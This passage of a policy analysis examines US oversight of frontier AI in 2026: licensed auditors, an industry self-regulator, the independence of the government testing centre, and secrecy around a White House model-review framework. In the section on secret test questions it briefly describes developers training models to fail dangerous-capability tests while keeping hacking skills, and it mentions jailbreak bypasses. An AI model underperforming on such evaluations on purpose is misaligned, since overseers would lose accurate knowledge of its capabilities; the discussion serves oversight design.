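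The revised bill also tries to make auditors more candid. The June draft required that an auditor lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, even if the developer had ignored the auditor's warning. The FRONTIER Act lets the auditor keep its licence if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. The change is sensible, but it also confirms that the drafters expect some developers to reject good advice.

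Verification might take 18 months or more to begin. The new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor after the first suitable one received a licence. If no suitable organisation applied, the duty to hire one would never begin. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent.

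OpenAI, which would be subject to the audits, supports them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The June draft would also have overridden some state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called that idea a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The bill is still pending in the House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor.

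### An industry body like the one that polices brokers

Daws reported in October that Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force might permit a self-regulatory organisation, which would let the industry write and police its own safety and security standards. Neither the White House nor the companies had announced one by early December. The companies have instead promised to hire outside auditors, who are not licensed.

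The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a working example of a private regulator. It is a non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, and almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to it. Clayton knows it well because from 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it. The table compares FINRA's powers with those in the two proposals for AI.

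| | FINRA and the SEC | Ball's proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules | FINRA, with SEC approval for most changes | Each private body | Each auditor proposes its methods; the Under Secretary approves them and sets minimum requirements |
| Who must take part | Nearly all brokerages that serve the public | Nobody | The largest developers |
| Who disciplines a company | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it; the SEC can also take action | The private body can cancel its certificate | The Attorney General and participating states can seek fines in court |
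| Who hears an appeal | FINRA's appeals council, then the SEC, then a federal appeals court | Not specified | No appeal against an auditor's findings |

FINRA's power comes mainly from compulsory membership. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally can't keep serving the public, while a developer that lost Ball's certificate could keep selling its models but would face more lawsuits. If Clayton's organisation were voluntary, a company that disliked its decisions could leave.

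The SEC can also change FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably can't have the final say on whether a company may stay in business. For the same reason, an industry organisation that could stop a developer from releasing models would probably need a public agency above it. No agency has that role for AI, and the Force is temporary.

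Another difference is that the AI industry is more concentrated. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single brokerage can easily control it. If the six companies that signed the September accord set up an AI organisation, each would be judging its closest competitors. They might go easy on one another, or agree on standards that only large companies could afford. Having people from outside the industry on the board, as FINRA does, would help.

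### Whether developers would shop for lenient auditors

If developers can choose their examiners, an examiner who fails too many of them may run out of customers. Credit rating agencies have this problem. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate it, and can try another agency if it expects a low rating. Before the financial crisis, a high rating also had legal value, because banks could hold less capital against highly rated bonds. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

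Bad forecasts of house prices also contributed to those ratings, so the ratings don't prove that competition was to blame. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found more direct evidence in the market for corporate bonds. As Fitch, a third agency, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

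Ball's main remedy for a lenient body is the threat to withdraw its licence. The rating agencies give some reason to doubt that threat. After the crisis, the SEC did not withdraw the registration of any of the three large agencies, although it had the power to. Markets relied on them, and there were few alternatives. AI auditors could become just as hard to replace, because few people can do the work. A commission would also hesitate to strip several developers of legal protection over one auditor's failure.

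Smaller penalties might be more credible. In 2015 the SEC barred Standard & Poor's for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage security. An AI commission could similarly stop an auditor from taking new clients, or give its existing clients three months to find another auditor.

Both proposals also try to keep auditors independent of the companies they examine. Ball suggests making auditors' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would have to disclose who funds them, and the Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one. Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the verification organisations were independent. But the Act also weakens one reason for auditors to be careful, because victims could sue a licensed auditor only for deaths or serious injuries caused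 by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few firms would accept the work, since one missed flaw could cost them billions.

Developers would still choose their own auditors under both plans, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this matters a great deal. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to randomly assign auditors to some factories, pay the auditors from a central fund and recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they examined cut their pollution.

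The Commerce Department could use the same method by assigning licensed auditors and paying them from fees charged to all large developers. Developers could then no longer choose a more lenient auditor, but they also couldn't choose a faster or cheaper one, so Ball would lose some of the competition he wants. In 2010, the U.S. Senate voted for a similar system for some credit ratings, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

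Aircraft certification shows the risk of relying too heavily on outside examiners. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee found that some of these employees had known about safety problems and not told the agency. AI auditors would not be the developer's own staff, which should help. But the government would still need its own testers to notice when private examiners miss something, so licensing can't fully replace CAISI.

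### The decisions this leaves open

Suppose a licensed auditor reports on 1 March that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are inadequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has until 15 March to reply, and it offers to make half of the recommended changes. The auditor has until 22 March to give its opinion on whether that is enough, and it concludes that it isn't. The developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary by 31 March, but it may still release its next model on 1 April.

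The auditor has come close to determining the model's risk, although it judged the company's safeguards as a whole and may never have tested the new model. No government official decides whether the model can be released. The auditor can't order mitigation, and in Ball's version it could at most cancel the developer's certificate. The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then restrict the model. If a danger is serious but not yet imminent, the Act gives no official clear power to make the developer fix the fault, unless the Under Secretary's later rules on corrective action do so.

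## Whether the office that tests models should be independent of those who decide

All five views require a government office that can test frontier models, if only to check the work of private auditors. They leave open how independent that office should be of the people who act on its results.

One argument for keeping testers close to decision-makers is that they can answer questions before a decision is made. Transformer cites a Politico report naming seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. None of them worked for CAISI, whose director didn't hold technical meetings with Anthropic until the following Monday. Companies also take their warnings to people with influence. Amazon told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about its jailbreak, and a source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said that the private sector trusts Bessent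 as a "sober actor". According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), some people think that moving the testers closer to President Trump could also give them more prominence and perhaps more funding.

The critics in the same article fear that officials could change or tone down test findings to suit the technology industry. This could happen without anyone ordering it, because a director whom a minister can dismiss at any time soon learns which results are unwelcome. The director may then soften the wording or leave a borderline result out of the summary. The minister then reads a report shaped by their own preferences, perhaps without realising it.

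Opponents of independence worry that leaders will ignore an independent office, while supporters worry that testers who answer to those leaders will tell them what they want to hear. A law could address both concerns by protecting the office's director from dismissal and guaranteeing the director a place in the meetings where officials decide. The United States has not yet done either.

### What has happened to the American centre

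The US AI Safety Institute began under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Axios reported that it continued to test models, although many had expected it to switch from AI safety to speeding up AI. It took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after the White House adopted the term "super intelligence".

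In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Burns lost the job within four days, and accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. It is reasonable to be wary of a tester who recently worked for a company the centre tests, but the centre could have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models. A rule against former employees of AI companies would also exclude many of the people who know how to test those models.

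In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Later that month, his office helped persuade OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so an official who took part in decisions about models had also helped to stop the testers from publishing.

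One reason for the pause was the administration's worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also thought the executive order gave a new group of agencies work that CAISI was already doing. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

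The pause was narrower than some later reports suggest. ABC News wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing research, but NIST's list of the centre's publications includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and three later assessments of Chinese models. One of these, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. This is weak evidence that staff still report what they find, because the administration had little to gain from praising a Chinese model. The list includes no new assessment of an American model, where a bad result could embarrass a company that the White House works with.

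In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The administration had instructed CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study both and publish the results as appropriate.

CAISI played only a marginal role in the June decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI, although Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do. Because CAISI's reports were on hold, the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

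Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. But Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November.

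On that day, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The claim comes from two anonymous former officials, who did not say which office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. If they are right, the informality of the arrangement matters as much as the White House's involvement, because Congress would have little to inspect without a written order setting out who may see the centre's results and who may change them.

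These events show how much control political leaders have over the office. Within eight months, and without a vote in Congress, those leaders replaced its director, stopped some of its reports and apparently changed whom its staff answer to. None of this proves that anyone has softened a finding. No public evidence links Burns's or Fall's departure to a test result, and Burns left after less than a week.

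### Comparing the centre with Britain's AISI

Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, while ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The comparisons differ mostly because they count CAISI's funding differently. ABC News uses the amount Congress appropriated for CAISI this year, which is up to $10 million. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million. An AISI budget of $84 million would fit both comparisons, since it is 5.6 times $15 million and 8.4 times $10 million.

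The six-to-one ratio better shows what each office can spend this year, but the loan will run out, so the eight-to-one ratio is a better measure of the funding they can rely on. AISI has more than three times as many staff, so it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. The extra money could pay for higher salaries or more computing power.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that CAISI needs resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. The centre is small but has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

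The British institute also appears to have more influence across government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and the interim director it appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

AISI is the best evidence for keeping the testing office close to those who decide. It is part of a ministry and has no more power over developers than CAISI has, yet people listen to it more. AISI's larger budget probably explains some of the difference, since it pays for a larger team that finds more flaws, and officials listen more to an office that keeps finding them.

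British experience may not apply well to the United States. Most of the leading models AISI tests come from American companies, so a bad result does less damage to a British minister than to an American one, although Britain also wants those companies to invest there. A new president also replaces many more senior officials than a new prime minister does, so an office whose influence depended on knowing those officials could lose it when the administration changed.

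### Proposals to protect or move the centre

Members of Congress have proposed establishing the centre in law, moving it out of NIST, or placing it in another department, and each proposal addresses a different weakness.

A statute would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and more stable jobs might attract better staff. Obernolte, Foushee and colleagues (2026) introduced the main bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), on 18 June with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. It would keep the centre inside NIST but rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

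Moving the centre out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department would make sense if the centre took on a larger role. The June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have it license and supervise private auditors. That is close to regulation, whereas NIST mostly develops measurements and voluntary standards. The table compares the draft with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

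| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside NIST | In Commerce, outside NIST |
| Who appoints the director | Commerce Secretary, through an under secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Protection from dismissal | None | None |
| Funding authorised | $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers |
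| Access to the White House | Director joins meetings on AI policy and can send findings to the National Security Council and the science office | Same |
| Publication of the centre's own tests | At the director's discretion | No specific rule |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years |

Both texts would give testers more access to decision-makers than protection from dismissal. The director would have a right to join White House discussions on AI policy and could send an assessment to the National Security Council without the Commerce Secretary's permission. But the Secretary could still dismiss a director after four days. H.R. 9363 would require an appointment within three months of becoming law but sets no penalty for missing that deadline.

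Both also contain a clause protecting information that developers give the centre. No government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. This encourages companies to cooperate, but if read broadly, the clause could prevent the Commerce Department from basing a mitigation order on a test of a model that the developer had supplied. The department might then have to find the same flaw again by other means. Congress could avoid this by exempting findings of serious and imminent danger.

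Both texts set only a ceiling on funding, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that limits how much a bill can authorise. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman said the centre should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed. At $20 million, the centre would have about a quarter of AISI's budget, and H.R. 9363 would let it hire at most 15 experts under the bill's special pay rules.

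Fees from developers would make the centre less dependent on Congress's yearly budget. They could also make it reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, unless the law required payment regardless of the test results. The draft lets the director set fees but doesn't require any.

The most ambitious idea is to move the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered this because the Commerce Department's mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, War has knowledge of military uses, and State handles diplomacy. But each department has its own interests, such as the War Department's wish to use the strongest models. No bill in Congress would move the centre to another department, and H.R. 9363 would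 only let the Commerce Secretary study moving it within Commerce.

Like the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9363 will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

### What breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission solved

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1956, the AEC's expert advisory committee said there was not enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway and withheld the committee's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to report publicly on reactor licence applications.

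That protected the advisers but not the AEC's own researchers. By the early 1970s, the AEC's regulators wanted more experiments on whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown if a large pipe broke. The division that developed new reactors controlled the research money and had other priorities. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's laboratories said they doubted the official assumptions about cooling, and some said they had been pressured to keep their doubts quiet.

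In 1974, Congress abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and licensing and got its own research office. A separate agency took over reactor development and nuclear weapons, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Safety staff no longer worked for people whose job was to expand nuclear power, and they could pay for experiments that reactor developers would rather not fund.

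The split did not ensure that anyone acted on a warning. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the fault cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC knew about the incident, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They made much the same mistake in March 1979, and about half the reactor core melted. The NRC had inherited much of the AEC's staff and many of its rules, and President Carter's commission on the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived there too.

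Legal independence has also protected officials less than the law suggests. By law, a president may remove a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the White House had given no cause.

When Congress separated nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power, it left testing and licensing together in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which examines a reactor design and then decides whether to approve it. This precedent is a good argument against having AI testers work for people whose main job is to promote AI. It provides much less evidence about whether testers can work for a regulator whose only job is safety.

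By that standard, the American centre has a problem that a statute alone would not fix. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties both testing American models and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. Staff could find a serious flaw in an American model while their colleagues were telling the European Commission that its rules were excessive. H.R. 9363 would keep both roles in the centre, requiring it to support American leadership in AI as well as measure AI's risks. Moving the centre to the Department of Energy would be an odd remedy, since that department inherited the AEC's promotional role. Giving the advocacy to another part of the Commerce Department would be simpler.

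### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would be how often test findings changed government decisions when the testing office was independent and when it was not. Nobody has published such a count for CAISI or AISI. In the best-known successes, such as OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent, the findings changed a developer's decision rather than a government's. To count changes in government decisions, each office would have to record what its testers recommended before any minister saw the report, and what the government then did.

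The share of reported problems that officials act on could be a misleading way to compare testing offices. Suppose an office close to the president tests 20 models and reports four serious problems, and officials act on three. An independent office tests 20 equally risky models and reports eight, and officials act on four. The first office has the higher rate, at 75% against 50%, but the second has changed more decisions. The second may also have raised more false alarms, which other laboratories would detect by repeating its tests.

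Repeating tests would also reveal softened findings. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If they instead tested the same American models separately and exchanged sealed reports, and CAISI's conclusions were consistently milder than AISI's, that would suggest political pressure, especially if the raw scores agreed. Investigators could also compare drafts of a report from before and after White House officials read it.

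Congress's auditors could do this work without publishing anything that would help an attacker. A Senate bill to create the centre by statute already provides for reports and audits by them and an inspector general, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The auditors would need access to the drafts and any White House instructions, including informal ones.

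## Whether the criteria and reasons for decisions should be public

An auditor with access to draft reports could catch officials softening a finding, but a developer would still not know what standard its next model had to meet, and a hospital would not know why a tool it relied on had been withdrawn. How much they should be told depends on the kind of information. A government could publish its procedure (who decides, by when, and how to appeal), the threshold that triggers a review, the test questions, or the reasons for a decision. Secrecy is much easier to defend for the test questions than for the procedure.

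### What secrecy protects

The best reason for classifying a cyber threshold is that it can reveal what the NSA knows about attackers, since a sensible threshold depends on what they can already do. For example, if a foreign service had tried and failed to break into a common make of power-station controller, and the NSA then published a rule covering any model that could do it, the service could guess that the Americans knew it had failed.

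Test questions need to be kept secret because developers could cheat. A developer wants its model to score low on a test for dangerous capabilities. If it knew which simulated networks the testers use, it could train the model to fail on those and leave its other hacking abilities intact. Detailed results could also help attackers. If a public report showed that one model was unusually good at breaking into hospital servers, criminals would know which model to steal or jailbreak.

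Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the American secrecy may be unavoidable. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports another defence, that the framework for reviewing models will keep changing. This defence is weaker because agencies often publish rules they expect to revise. China published its pass marks for chatbots in 2024 and largely carried them over into a national standard the next year.

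### What publication makes possible

Developers can prepare only for rules they know. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody understands very well what will cause problems for a model under the American framework.

Publishing the criteria and reasons also lets outsiders check whether officials treat similar cases alike. Suppose two models each complete six of ten simulated intrusions, and officials clear one in a week but hold the other for two months. They may have a good reason, such as weaker safeguards on the second model. But if the threshold, scores and reasons are all secret, outsiders can't tell whether the delay was justified or due to a grudge. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while a rival in which the president's family has invested releases its own.

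Publishing the criteria and reasons also lets outsiders find honest mistakes. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected in The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of benchmarks it can't see. In June, Anthropic could test eight other models against Amazon's bypass only because it had learned what the bypass was.

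Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a sensible distinction when he told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

### Published computing figures and a classified cyber test

The EU and South Korea publish their thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model. The United States uses a classified benchmark that measures what a model can do. President Biden's 2023 order also relied on computing power, and Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes the new benchmark as a possible change of approach.

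| | EU | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Training operations | Training operations, plus advanced technology and serious potential effects | Cyber capabilities |
| Level | 10^25 | 10^26 | Classified |
| Can a developer check its own model? | Yes | Partly, since the other conditions need judgment | Only by asking the government |
| Can officials include a model below the figure? | Yes, if it is equally capable | No | Unknown |

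A computing threshold can miss a capable model that took less computing to train. Developers can estimate the number of training operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) and by six. For example, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations.

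A year later, another developer trains Model B on cleaner data, some of it written by a stronger model. B has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needs 9 × 10^24 operations, a quarter as many as A. B is just as good as A at breaking into networks. Model C is much larger, with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, but its developer trained it mainly for translation. The last column uses an invented cyber threshold of five intrusions out of ten.

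| Model | Training operations | Intrusions out of ten | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Above the cyber threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 9 × 10^24 | 7 | No | No | Yes |
| C | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

The European figure does not cover B, so the Commission would have to notice the model and add it by a separate decision. The Korean figure leaves out both models that are skilled at hacking and covers only the translation model, which the law's other conditions might then exclude. The cyber test sorts all three correctly but does not cover biological and other dangers.

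A computing figure is still useful as an easy first filter for deciding which models to test, provided officials can add efficient models like B to the list. A developer knows the figure before training starts, and publishing it reveals nothing about foreign spies.

A capability threshold doesn't have to be secret. OpenAI's public safety policy defines a "critical" cyber capability, roughly, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. That description shows developers roughly where the threshold is and is of little use to attackers. The NSA could publish a similar description and keep its test tasks and scores classified. Doing so might not require a new order, because the word "classified" in Executive Order 14409 describes the benchmarking process and doesn't clearly cover a general description of the threshold.

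### A seven-page framework that few people have read

The White House has kept the voluntary framework secret, although the order did not classify it. The framework sets out how developers work with the government before a release.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework. Officials briefed a larger group on 4 August. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and Mitchell adds Google. Semafor reported that even the large developers had not seen the details before that meeting, so the three that commented may have seen only an early version.

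People briefed on the meetings described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, which would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. If this account is right, the framework contains little that would help an attacker, and publishing it would mainly show that it is vague.

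The secrecy is hardest on companies that have not seen the rules. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read them. A start-up has to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms. The framework excludes open-weight models for now, though officials told companies that it might cover them later. Some developers of such models fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

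Allied governments have a similar problem. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Britain's AISI would need to know because it tests American models before release.

The White House has said little in its own defence. One official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified documents "to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the executive order doesn't require publication, so the official's position is fair on that narrow legal point.

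In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the text of the White House AI framework to be released, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). They argued in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government, and that open debate would help it keep its lead over China.

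### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis from four federal bodies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and BIS, the export-control office. On 1 September it sued them. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Protect Democracy told the court that models were already passing through the secret review, and that California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

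The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long, with nearly all of the useful text blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents.

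The Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release the records in a letter on 30 October, which included an index of them. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. That date supports the White House's statement that it met its 1 August deadline, although the law firm Spencer Fane wrote that it had not. The record the government cites for its legal authority is only a draft executive order from May.

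The other 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. In July, the claim that officials controlled this access rested largely on anonymous sources. The index is much better evidence because the government wrote it. The government also says the names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose partners and officials approve them.

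Some of the government's grounds for withholding information are stronger than others. It is reasonable to protect the partner lists as confidential business information, since a bank may not want criminals to know that it is looking for security flaws in its own network.

The national security exemption covers only properly classified documents, and in August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified. Agencies can classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter rules. The government also relies on a 2015 cybersecurity law, which mainly protects information that companies share with officials about threats and defences. It isn't obvious why that law would protect rules that officials wrote themselves.

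The government's last ground is the protection for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records". Courts usually require agencies to disclose final policies, but they give more protection to documents from the president's circle. In 2013, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified directive on global development that President Obama had circulated widely inside the government. Other judges don't have to follow that ruling, and courts rarely second-guess a classification.

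Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November. Protect Democracy could win and still get the framework too late to influence the decisions made under it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Education Department took 171 days on average to answer a simple request.

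### Whether a voluntary framework amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps taken so far add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials set the standards, decide who gets early access and, in practice, influence when the public gets a model. In June, they also showed what they could do to a company that refused. Similarly, a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

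Developers may also have reasons other than fear to join. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the executive order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with trusted partners, so a developer and the government could keep it from everyone else indefinitely. Large developers might welcome this because it would give them official backing and put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

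The administration denies that it licenses anything, and section 3(c) of the order supports that denial. The administration can also point out that open-weight models are excluded, which would be an odd gap in a licensing system, and that the June export controls rest on a separate law.

Licensing normally means that a company needs permission to act and faces a penalty for acting without it. The events of June looked much like licensing by that standard, because Anthropic lost two models within hours of refusing a request.

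There is less evidence since August. No developer is publicly known to have skipped the framework, so nobody outside government knows whether officials would punish one that did. Publishing the text could help the administration by showing that companies can leave without consequences, if that is true.

Calling the arrangement licensing also doesn't settle whether government should have such a power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

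### What a court can review

A company that thinks a federal agency has treated it unfairly would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or have too little evidence behind them. Export controls are largely an exception, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave them, but it generally can't win just by showing that the evidence was weak.

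Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers some support. Commerce's rules control the source code that programmers write, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. Commerce might argue that foreigners could use a model's answers to train a copy, but that is also laborious, so it is hard to see why it should count when reconstructing source code doesn't.

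The court may never decide this question. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to overturn.

A voluntary framework is even harder to challenge. Courts usually review final decisions with legal consequences, and a request formally has none. Under section 5(c), the executive order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't sue officials for breaking the order if they kept its model for 50 days instead of 30. The developer could still sue under a statute or the Constitution.

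In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors "advice" about objectionable titles, along with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The justices treated the advice as censorship because the distributors were not really free to ignore it. A developer could make the same argument about a request from the White House, but only to the extent that releasing a model counts as speech.

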